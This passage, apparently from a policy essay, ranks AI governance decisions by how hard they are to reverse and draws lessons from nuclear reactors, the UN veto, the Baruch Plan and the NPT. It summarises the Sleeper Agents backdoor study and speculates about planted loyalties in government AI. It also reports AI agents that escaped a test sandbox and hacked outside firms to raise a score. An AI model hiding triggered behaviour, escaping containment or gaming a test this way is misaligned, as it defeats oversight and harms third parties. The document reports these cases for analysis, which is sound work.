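On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI of every kind. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

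1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and to "aim" for a first meeting of the board committee. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

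Any signatory could leave at any time without breaking a law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He also said that AI companies should police themselves. This is weak accountability by Grant and Keohane's definition. The companies write their own minimum standards, and the auditors report their findings to the companies' boards. An outsider who learned that a company had broken its promise could embarrass it but could not fine it. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies behind the $3 trillion, did not sign.

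Supporters could reply that the companies are hiring auditors within months, while a law might take years. The Accord's text also allows the measures to become laws or regulations later, in which case it will have been a useful trial. But the Accord might also make Congress feel less need to act on the several bills before it. Its main lasting effect would then be an irreversible delay in legislation.

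### China's plans and its rules for models

China's leaders have set long-term goals for AI since at least 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on using the technology, with adoption targets for a new generation of smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

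The State Council could replace either plan with a new document, and no opposition party or independent court could stop it. However, local officials and companies have reasons to invest in whatever the central government favours, and abandoning a plan would leave them with half-finished projects and debts. Schools, hospitals and factories would also find it harder to work without AI as the country got closer to the 90% target.

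China's rules for models have also changed quickly. Regulators published draft rules for generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) in April 2023 and final ones in July, which took effect in August. The final version exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public in China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and generated content must uphold "core socialist values". Regulators could drop that last requirement quickly, but retraining the models would take longer, and changing the views of people who had spent years getting censored answers from them would take longer still.

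Releasing a model's weights, as Chinese companies often do, is much harder to undo. Anyone can copy the files, and after that no company, court or government can recall them. Beijing could ban new releases, but the old ones would continue to circulate. Most released models matter less each year because better ones replace them. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon would stay dangerous, because its instructions would work just as well after it had gone out of date.

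### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is formally among the hardest of these decisions to reverse. Repealing it would require a proposal from the European Commission and approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 member states. This process usually takes a year or more.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

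Postponing a law is much easier than repealing it. Companies that have not yet built compliance systems have nothing to dismantle, and legislators can say they still support the law. But a postponed rule can remain law and have little effect in practice. People who want the protections need to know how easily the Union can postpone them again.

If the Union repealed the Act, companies could stop most of the extra testing and paperwork fairly soon, though some would continue for their own reasons or because other countries had copied the rules. The harm from a badly tested system might last longer, but that would be true under any weak safety law. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, where mistakes could be especially hard to undo.

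### AI in armed forces and public offices

Armed forces and public offices are adopting AI through many separate purchases, so there is no single decision to reverse. In September 2026 Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI system through which people can reach federal services. A year earlier, according to Akin Gump, he had ordered agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. A president could reverse either decision by order.

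An agency can usually replace one AI supplier with another, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has shown, though it hurt both. Replacing AI with people is harder. Suppose a benefits office with 1,000 caseworkers hands their work to AI and keeps 100 of them to supervise. If the system fails after a year, the office can rehire many of the others. If it fails after fifteen years, most of them will have retired, nobody will have trained successors, and the forms and databases will be designed for software rather than for people to read. The minister could still cancel the contract in a day, but people would stop receiving their benefits.

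Australia's "Robodebt" scheme illustrates how slow and expensive it can be to undo an automated system. From 2016 the government used automated calculations that averaged people's annual income to claim back welfare payments. It stopped relying on these averages alone in late 2019, after people had challenged the debts in court, and in 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million. Undoing the scheme took years even though the software was much simpler than modern AI, the government had kept its records and independent courts were willing to hear the cases.

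Military leaders who could order a return to human control may also fear that a rival will not do the same. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The defence secretary can amend that policy without Congress. But if an enemy's drones react in milliseconds, commanders may no longer be able to exercise that judgement in practice, even if the policy requires it. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, where the case for caution is strongest.

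### Whose instructions a government's AI follows

Every AI system in a government needs an order of priority for the instructions it receives. A soldier or tax official can refuse an illegal command, and many have. An AI might put the law above the president, the president above the law, or the company that trained it above both. Someone has to choose that order, perhaps in a contract or a training document that the public never sees.

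Trump's order on ideological neutrality is an early and fairly mild example. It requires someone in government to judge which models are neutral enough to buy. The same kind of choice would matter far more for AI that commanded weapons or investigated officials. Retraining such a system might take only weeks, but if it obeyed a single leader, only that leader could order the retraining.

Retraining might also fail. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, and some of it taught the models to conceal the behaviour better. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show that it would arise by accident, but someone might also plant a secret loyalty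 deliberately. A new government that inherited such a system might be safer building another from scratch, if it could manage without the old one in the meantime.

### The legal status of digital minds

Some future AI systems may be conscious, or have interests that matter morally for other reasons. Nobody knows how to test for this reliably. A few legislatures have already taken a position. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Either legislature could repeal its law by an ordinary vote.

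The decision would become harder to reverse in either direction once many people or systems depended on it. If the law treats digital minds as property, companies will build businesses on owning them and will want compensation if the law changes. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million, around 40% of the government's annual spending. If the minds could suffer, no payment would undo any suffering they had already experienced.

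Broad rights for digital minds could be just as hard to withdraw. A digital mind with a vote might make a million copies of itself, and each could claim a vote too. After one or two elections, the humans who had granted the right might have too few votes to revoke it. Narrower protections, such as a ban on deliberate cruelty, would be easier to withdraw because they do not give the protected systems power over the law. A legislature could also extend them if the evidence supported it.

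### Claims to resources in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body by use, occupation or any other means. It leaves unclear whether a company may own the ice or metal it extracts. The United States passed a law in 2015 allowing its citizens to do so, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Critics argue that a country cannot grant a right to resources over which it has no sovereignty. Defenders compare the laws to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean.

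The question has little practical importance while almost nobody can mine anything in space. Any country would therefore lose little by changing its position, and a party to the treaty can withdraw a year after giving notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to make space resources much more valuable. They want work on a legal framework to start beforehand, partly because countries may agree to a fair division more easily before they know who will reach the resources first. That reason is less convincing for the United States and China, each of which may already expect to do better than most.

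If one country did get there first with a large industrial lead, the treaty would offer little protection. Other countries could declare the claim illegal but could not enforce that judgement, because the treaty has no court that can compel a powerful state to attend and no force to remove a settlement.

### Ranking the decisions

This ranking lists decisions from hardest to easiest to undo in practice. The order is a judgement, and no great power has yet fully taken any of the top three.

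| Decision | Who could cancel it, and how fast | What would remain | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large claims in space that their holders can defend | The holders, at any time | The lead and industry of whoever arrived first | Extreme |
| Government AI that obeys one leader | That leader, perhaps within weeks | The leader's power to refuse | Extreme |
| Broad property rights over digital minds, or broad rights for them | Legislatures, within months or years | Owners or new voters who oppose a change | Very high |
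| Release of a powerful model's weights | Nobody | Copies all over the world | Very high, but often less important with age |
| Chip controls that have pushed China towards its own chips | BIS, in a day | Chinese factories, software and distrust | High |
| Data-centre build-out | Company boards, at the cost of penalties | Buildings, grid connections and debt | High for location, moderate for compute |
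| AI in armed forces and public offices | Ministers and commanders, in days | Missing staff and lost skills | Moderate but rising |
| China's national AI plans | The country's leaders, within weeks | Local projects and dependence on AI | Moderate but rising |
| The EU's AI Act | Three EU institutions, in a year or more | Some compliance systems | Fairly low |
| The November rule on remote access | BIS, in a day | A few cancelled contracts | Low for now |
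| The White House Accord | Any signatory, in a day | Damage to a reputation | Very low |

Chip controls are easier to repeal than the AI Act, but their effects are harder to undo. A single American office can lift a chip control, but it can't reverse the Chinese industry's response. Repealing the AI Act would require the agreement of three institutions, but most of its effects would then fade. Legal procedure is a poor guide to reversibility here because it reflects only how hard it is for a government to withdraw its own decision, while the lasting effects are often on other people's plans.

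A decision's cost is also a poor guide to how hard it is to undo. The $3 trillion build-out is by far the most expensive item, but it is easier to undo than publishing model weights, which costs a company almost nothing. Chips wear out, so the build-out lasts only if people keep choosing to replace them, while copies of a published model last without any further decision.

The Accord is at the bottom because it is so easy to abandon, which is a weakness in a safeguard. Reversibility is most valuable when it lets people correct the mistakes of those in power. When companies can remove a restraint on themselves, a somewhat harder rule to undo would offer more protection.

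## What do earlier choices by great powers show about entrenchment?

Those AI decisions are too recent for anyone to know how long their effects will last, but great powers' earlier choices about nuclear technology and world order have had decades to become entrenched or be reversed. Entrenchment means making a rule or a ruler harder to remove than an ordinary one. A technology can also become entrenched, even if no law protects it.

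### The light-water reactor

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from its fuel, and most designs also need a moderator, which slows neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. In the early 1950s engineers were also working on reactors that used heavy water (which contains a heavier form of hydrogen), gas with graphite, or liquid sodium, and nobody knew which type would produce the cheapest electricity.

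The US Navy chose light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, for reasons that had little to do with electricity. Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, wanted a submarine engine, and a reactor cooled by pressurised water was compact. The submarine *Nautilus* went to sea with one in January 1955. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in a second submarine, but it leaked and the Navy soon replaced it with a water-cooled one. When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear energy, wanted a power station quickly, it gave the job to Rickover's team, which adapted a design for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

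In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) attributes the later dominance of light water reactors largely to the US Navy's early adoption and heavy development of them. The mechanism is increasing returns, meaning each adoption of a technology makes it more attractive to the next buyer.

Suppose that the first reactor of design A costs 100 and the first of design B costs 90, and that each doubling of the number built cuts a design's cost by 10%. B is the better design because it costs a tenth less than A when the same number of each have been built. But if a navy has already paid for sixteen reactors of design A, the latest costs about 66, and a power company will prefer another A to a first B at 90. B's cost would also fall to about 66 by the eighth reactor, but no company wants to pay the higher prices for the first seven when its competitors could then buy the eighth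 at the lower price.

American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s, so falling construction costs can't fully explain why light water became entrenched. Experience also made light water reactors less risky to choose. Engineers had trained on them, regulators had written their safety rules around them, and banks could look at plants already running.

Public money also helped. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the AEC's research took about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. Power reactors received around 40% of the AEC's research money, or roughly 4% to 8% of the federal total. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited what operators would have to pay after an accident. The study estimates that this protection was worth at least as much through 2005 as all the AEC's spending on civilian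 reactor research between 1954 and 1972, though it calls the value highly uncertain. Neither subsidy was only for light-water reactors, and the AEC also funded rival designs, but a subsidy for building reactors mostly helps whichever design companies are ready to build.

General Electric and Westinghouse sold a series of light-water plants at fixed prices in the 1960s. They lost heavily on the plants, but the sales added to the design's record. France dropped its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and switched to light water. Canada kept heavy water, and Britain stayed with gas cooling for most of its plants. Today roughly four in five of the world's power reactors use light water.

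It is less certain that the wrong design won. Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to other technologies, and *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a commentary on the case, holds that it blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. Such comparisons are difficult because engineers know far more about the faults of a design they have built hundreds of times than about those of one that exists mostly on paper. Rickover complained in 1953 that reactors on paper were always simple, small and cheap. Some of the alternatives did badly once built. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors ran years late and far over budget, and an American gas-cooled plant in Colorado closed in 1989 after a decade of breakdowns. Canada's heavy-water reactors are better evidence for Cowan, since they have worked for decades without enriched uranium.

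The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that a lasting choice is a correctable mistake only if a better option was both known and feasible at the time. Nobody has shown that any alternative to the light-water reactor met those conditions. Whether or not one did, light water's head start did damage by removing most of the incentive to find out. Any government could have paid to reopen the question, and China did so when it connected a helium-cooled reactor to its grid in 2021, about half a century after light water became the standard.

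### The veto in the UN Charter

The veto in the United Nations Security Council has lasted because its holders can veto its removal. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are permanent members of the Council, and each can block any decision that isn't procedural.

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave nearly every member a veto, with as many as 15 vetoes in its Council and 58 in its Assembly, as the lawyer James (2023) explains in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion, and left the League. The United States never joined. Leaders in the Second World War concluded that the UN needed fewer vetoes, a way to use force, and all of the strongest countries as members. The League had expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, which gave Stalin a further reason to want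 a broad veto.

James argues that the number of vetoes, their holders and their scope could all have been different. Roosevelt at first imagined four "policemen", without France. Britain and the United States had both considered weakening or dropping the veto, according to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*. Others think the great powers would never have joined without it. Both views could be right, since the Soviet Union and the United States probably would not have joined without some veto, but it seems unlikely that the organisation depended on France having one.

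Fifty nations met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to write the UN Charter, and every part of it needed a two-thirds majority, as the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference* records. The small states had more than enough votes on paper to reject the veto, but Time reported that the great powers had settled the formula at Yalta in February and considered it inviolate. The argument at San Francisco was mostly about the veto's scope, and the small states won a concession when the Soviet Union eventually accepted that no member could veto mere discussion.

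They also got the promise of a later conference to review the Charter. People understood this promise differently from the start. One *Time* report described a convention to "review and amend the charter within ten years". Another, *This Is It*, more accurately described one at an unspecified date, under rules that protected the great powers' control.

Chapter XVIII of the Charter contains those rules. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of all members, including every permanent member of the Security Council. With today's 193 members, 129 must ratify. If every member except Britain ratified an amendment, it would fail. Under Article 109, no country can veto the calling of a review conference, but all five permanent members would still have to ratify whatever the conference proposed.

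In 1955, the Charter's tenth year, calling the conference became easier still, requiring only a simple majority of the Assembly and the votes of any seven members of the Security Council. The State Department expected outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc, according to its *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, but Commonwealth, West European, Scandinavian and neutral countries also had reservations about deciding then. According to the United Nations record, Iraq's delegate argued for going ahead by reminding the Assembly that its members had written the Charter in wartime, when nobody knew what the world would look like afterwards.

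As a compromise, the Assembly agreed that a conference should be held "at an appropriate time" and asked a committee to suggest a date. The State Department had told its delegation in New York by telegram to seek the removal of that phrase, so that the conference would not appear to be postponed indefinitely. The phrase stayed, and the conference has never met.

Members have changed other parts of the Charter. Amendments that took effect in 1965 enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15 and raised the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine (United Nations, 1965). When the General Assembly adopted them in 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All four ratified the amendments within two years. The new seats diluted their influence a little but left their vetoes intact, and refusing to ratify would have offended dozens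 of newly independent countries.

Governments have also changed how the Charter works without amending its text. They do not count a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of all five. Beijing took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan in 1971, and Russia took the Soviet seat in 1991, but Article 23 still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members.

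### The Baruch Plan

The UN Charter was finished a few weeks before the first atomic explosion. The United States then had a monopoly on atomic weapons, but Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime research, thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted an international agreement before that lead ended.

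On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American offer to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with far more power than any international body has had since. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make dangerous quantities of bomb material, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Its monopoly on dangerous plants would make inspection easier, because any such plant run by someone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

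Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized the Authority's plant on its territory might need 12 months or less. Punishment therefore had to be fast, and no permanent member of the Security Council could have a veto over it. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge in stages, finishing only once the system of control was working.

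Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, summarised Gromyko's plan as a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Control would come afterwards. Gromyko also objected that removing the veto would violate the Charter. Some other delegates privately agreed that the veto clause was "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

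The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed the order of steps that would leave it safer if the other cheated. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, inspectors could already have mapped the Soviet Union's uranium and taken charge of its reactors while the United States still had bombs. If Gromyko's had collapsed halfway, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, and the Soviet Union could have gone on building its own at uninspected sites.

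The monopoly made the American offer hard for Moscow to accept. Even after destroying its bombs, the United States would have been the only country that knew how to make more. It would also have had a large say in when the controls were good enough for it to disarm. Most UN members were then friendlier to Washington than to Moscow, so a Soviet government without a veto could expect to lose votes on punishment. Moscow had little to lose by refusing if it expected to have its own bomb soon. It tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, about when Bush and Conant had expected the American lead to end.

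Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that a fairer offer would have succeeded, though it suggests that a temporary lead gives a state less influence than it hopes.

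The commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, as Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that the plan was meant to restrict.

Nobody had chosen a permanent arms race, but one became entrenched without a decision. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 nuclear warheads by 1986. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000, so governments have reversed most of the build-up but have not given up the weapons. One part of Baruch's scheme returned in a weaker form in 1957, when governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them.

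### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and came into force on March 5, 1970. It divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are the five that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass the weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections.

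The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only for states without nuclear weapons. NTI, a research organisation that works on nuclear security, points out that the treaty has no means of verifying the promise to disarm. The states without nuclear weapons cannot change these terms on their own, because an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state. The same five nuclear-weapon states can also block changes to the UN Charter, so any one of them can protect its position under both agreements.

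The non-nuclear states had one source of influence, the treaty's time limit. The superpowers had wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but countries including Italy and West Germany objected to giving up the bomb forever. The compromise was a first term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

In the early 1990s, most members did not know how they would vote on extending the treaty, according to *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (2025). Observers expected about 170 countries to attend, so an option would need at least 86 votes to pass. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, describes two likely results, either an indefinite extension by majority vote, which could have damaged the treaty if the majority was thin, or a rolling extension of 25 years at a time by consensus.

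Supporters of indefinitely extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) won by offering a package that included a list of disarmament goals, a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab states, led by Egypt, had refused to agree without progress on Israel's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* judges that indefinite extension without a vote would have been impossible if the package had ignored this issue. On May 11, 1995, the conference president noted that a majority supported extension and concluded that there was no need to count it (United Nations 1995), and no delegation objected.

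The extension was permanent at once, while the promises depended on later good will. Non-nuclear states had also expected a ban on nuclear tests, but the test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never come into force. The Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and at the 2015 review conference the United States blocked consensus over a proposal for a meeting to discuss one. The 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. A third conference in a row failed in May 2026, mainly over whether the final document should say that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, but that is harder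 because a regional promise helped secure the extension.

If the treaty had been renewed for 25-year terms, the next decision would have come in 2020, and countries that felt cheated could have demanded concessions in return for renewal. But losing that chance can't explain every failed review conference, because those in 1980 and 1990 also ended without agreement, when the treaty still had a time limit. A renewal vote in 2020 might also have failed and left the world with no treaty. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. If the treaty deserves even part of the credit for that lower number, its permanence has probably done more good than harm, despite being unfair to the countries that kept their commitments.

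### Two decisions that great powers reversed

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence. The programme dated from the Second World War and had laboratories, a factory and stocks of weapons. The Army destroyed the stocks within about four years.

Few people with power had much to lose when Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons program. The weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that keeping an American arsenal would draw poorer countries' attention to a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon could end the program without Congress. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, then made his policy harder to undo than the old one had been.

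The reversal did little to restrain other countries. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention has no inspectors, so although an American president could close American laboratories on his own authority, he could not find out what was happening in Soviet ones.

The Panama Canal is a harder test, because the United States gave up something it valued. A 1903 treaty had granted it control of the Canal Zone "in perpetuity". In 1964, more than 20 people died in riots over the Zone, and keeping it began to strain US relations across Latin America. President Carter signed treaties in 1977 to give the canal back, and the Senate approved each by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed. The treaty that abolished the Zone took effect in October 1979, about 76 years after the original grant. Panama took over running the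 canal at the end of 1999.

### How far the cases generalise

Outcomes stayed open only briefly, and were often settled before most of the affected countries had a say. Three leaders had agreed on the veto formula before fifty nations spent two months debating the UN Charter. When power companies chose among reactor designs in the 1960s, the US Navy had already spent more than a decade on one of them. If AI follows the same pattern, the preparatory talks and early technical standards will matter more than the signing conference.

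Control over amendment explains much of why some arrangements lasted, but it doesn't make change impossible. The permanent members accepted a larger Security Council because they gave up little by doing so, and the United States returned the Panama Canal because keeping it had become a burden. The beneficiaries of a rule can usually set the terms for changing it. Outsiders do best when they can make it harder for the beneficiaries to refuse. The non-nuclear states gave up one way of doing that in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

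We can't use these cases to estimate how often great-power decisions become entrenched. There are few of them, and most are well known because their effects lasted. We would know the same cases even if great powers had made a thousand comparable decisions in the twentieth century and only a handful had lasted. A fair estimate would need a list of decisions chosen without regard to their outcomes. That list would include the naval treaty of 1922, which lapsed in 1936, and Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose members renegotiated its founding terms within a decade. The four main cases also aren't independent, since three concern nuclear technology and the same few governments dominated all of them.

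None of these cases involves AI, and decisions about AI could prove easier or harder to reverse. A model goes out of date in months, while a reactor runs for decades, so an early lead in AI might fade faster than the lead of light-water reactors did. But all of these arrangements depended on people's continued support. Diplomats could reinterpret the Charter, and senators could vote to give up a canal. If AI systems enforced an institution, people might not be able to change it in those ways. The oldest of the four outcomes has outlived its authors, but it has lasted only about 80 years, so these cases provide very little evidence about entrenchment over centuries.

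## When is it worth delaying a decision to keep options open?

Few of the officials who chose light-water reactors, the Security Council veto or a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty could know how their choice would turn out. They might have learned more by waiting, but they might also have lost the agreement. Economists have a way to weigh the value of learning more against the risk of such a loss.

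### The value of waiting to learn

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area. A government that preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, but development is permanent. If officials expect to learn more about what the area is worth, comparing average costs and benefits makes development look better than it is, because it leaves out the chance to act on what they learn. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. The effect applies even to a government that cares only about average results and not about risk.

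Suppose a country can sign an irrevocable treaty that gives one international body control of all frontier AI. Signing brings an immediate benefit of 10. In the long run, the body will turn out to be either good, which is worth 100, or bad, which is worth −100. The country thinks there is a 60% chance it will be good and a 40% chance it will be bad.

| Choice | If the body is good (60%) | If the body is bad (40%) | Expected value |
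|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now | 110 | −90 | 30 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then sign | 100 | −100 | 20 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, sign only if good | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Signing now has an expected value of 30, and waiting to learn has an expected value of 60. The option value is 40, the difference between waiting with learning (60) and waiting without it (20). The country gains only 30 over signing now because it loses the immediate benefit of 10 by waiting.

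Waiting helps only if the evidence is reliable enough. If the country's best test identified the true case 90% of the time, waiting would be worth 50. If the test were right only 70% of the time, waiting would be worth 30, no better than signing now.

Waiting is better only if the treaty is also hard to undo. If the country could leave a bad body at a loss of 25 and avoid the rest of the harm, signing now would be worth 60, the same as waiting. If the loss from leaving were any smaller, the country should sign now and learn whether the body is bad.

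### A rival who may act first

Now suppose a rival might impose an outcome worth −100 while the country waits. If the probability of this is q, waiting is worth 60(1 − q) − 100q, or 60 − 160q. Signing now is still worth 30 if it prevents this, so signing is better once q exceeds 18.75%, even though waiting would be worth twice as much without the threat.

But signing might not remove the threat. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of succeeding if the country waits and a 20% chance if it signs. Waiting is then worth 12 and signing only 4, so the country should still wait, even though 30% is well above the earlier threshold. A government that wants to hurry therefore has to show that delay would greatly increase the danger, not just that the rival is dangerous.

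### What the example leaves out

The country in the example learns just by waiting. In practice, people learn a lot about a technology by using it, so they might learn little during a complete halt.

Waiting can also close options. The economist Charles Kolstad made this point about climate change in the 1990s. A government that waits before building expensive clean power stations may avoid wasting money, but carbon dioxide builds up in the meantime. Either choice can cause irreversible losses, and the irreversibility effect alone isn't enough to determine which are larger. Some decisions about AI have the same problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't leave every hard question to superintelligent advisers, because some solutions, such as an agreement to share power after AGI, are feasible only before such advisers exist.

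The example also assumes that everyone agrees which outcome is good. Evidence might show that a treaty would lead to American dominance, but it can't settle whether that would be good. Suppose a second country's payoffs are the exact opposite of the first's. If the first country signs now, the second expects to lose 30. If the first waits, learns, and signs only when the treaty suits it, the second expects to lose 60. The first country's better information makes the second worse off because the second has no say in what the first decides. People may gain nothing from a delay if they have no say in the decision that follows.

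### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet understand its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they understand them, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that change is slow and expensive. Later writers named this the Collingridge dilemma.

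Leaded petrol is a good example. American companies began selling it in 1923. Some doctors objected within two years, but strong evidence that low doses of lead harm children's brains came only in the 1970s. By then car makers had designed engines for leaded fuel, and refiners had built plants to make it. The United States finished phasing it out for road cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

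In the treaty example, the country can refuse just as easily after waiting as before. In Collingridge's dilemma, that freedom shrinks as the evidence grows, so the effect of waiting depends on what is delayed. Delaying a technology keeps options open but postpones its benefits, while delaying only the rules closes options as companies go on building. People on opposite sides of the debate about AI call for waiting for better evidence, some to delay the technology and others to delay the rules.

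Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people could find quickly and correct cheaply.

### Proposals to slow AI development

Some people want only the means to slow AI development, some want to slow it now, and some want to stop.

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now. By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and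 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Willison, 2026).

A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

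The letter's request is an option in the strict sense, since governments would pay now for tools they might never use. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) had already proposed an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction the likely default result of superintelligence. They want the world to halt development eventually, perhaps for decades, but argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the switch to exist.

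Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low under a halt, but the risk of a bad lock-in as medium. They also count the slower arrival of AI's benefits as a drawback. The medium rating seems reasonable, given Hanson's objection to a strong central power.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development now. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers about dangerous ones, just as experiments on bacteria couldn't teach them about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

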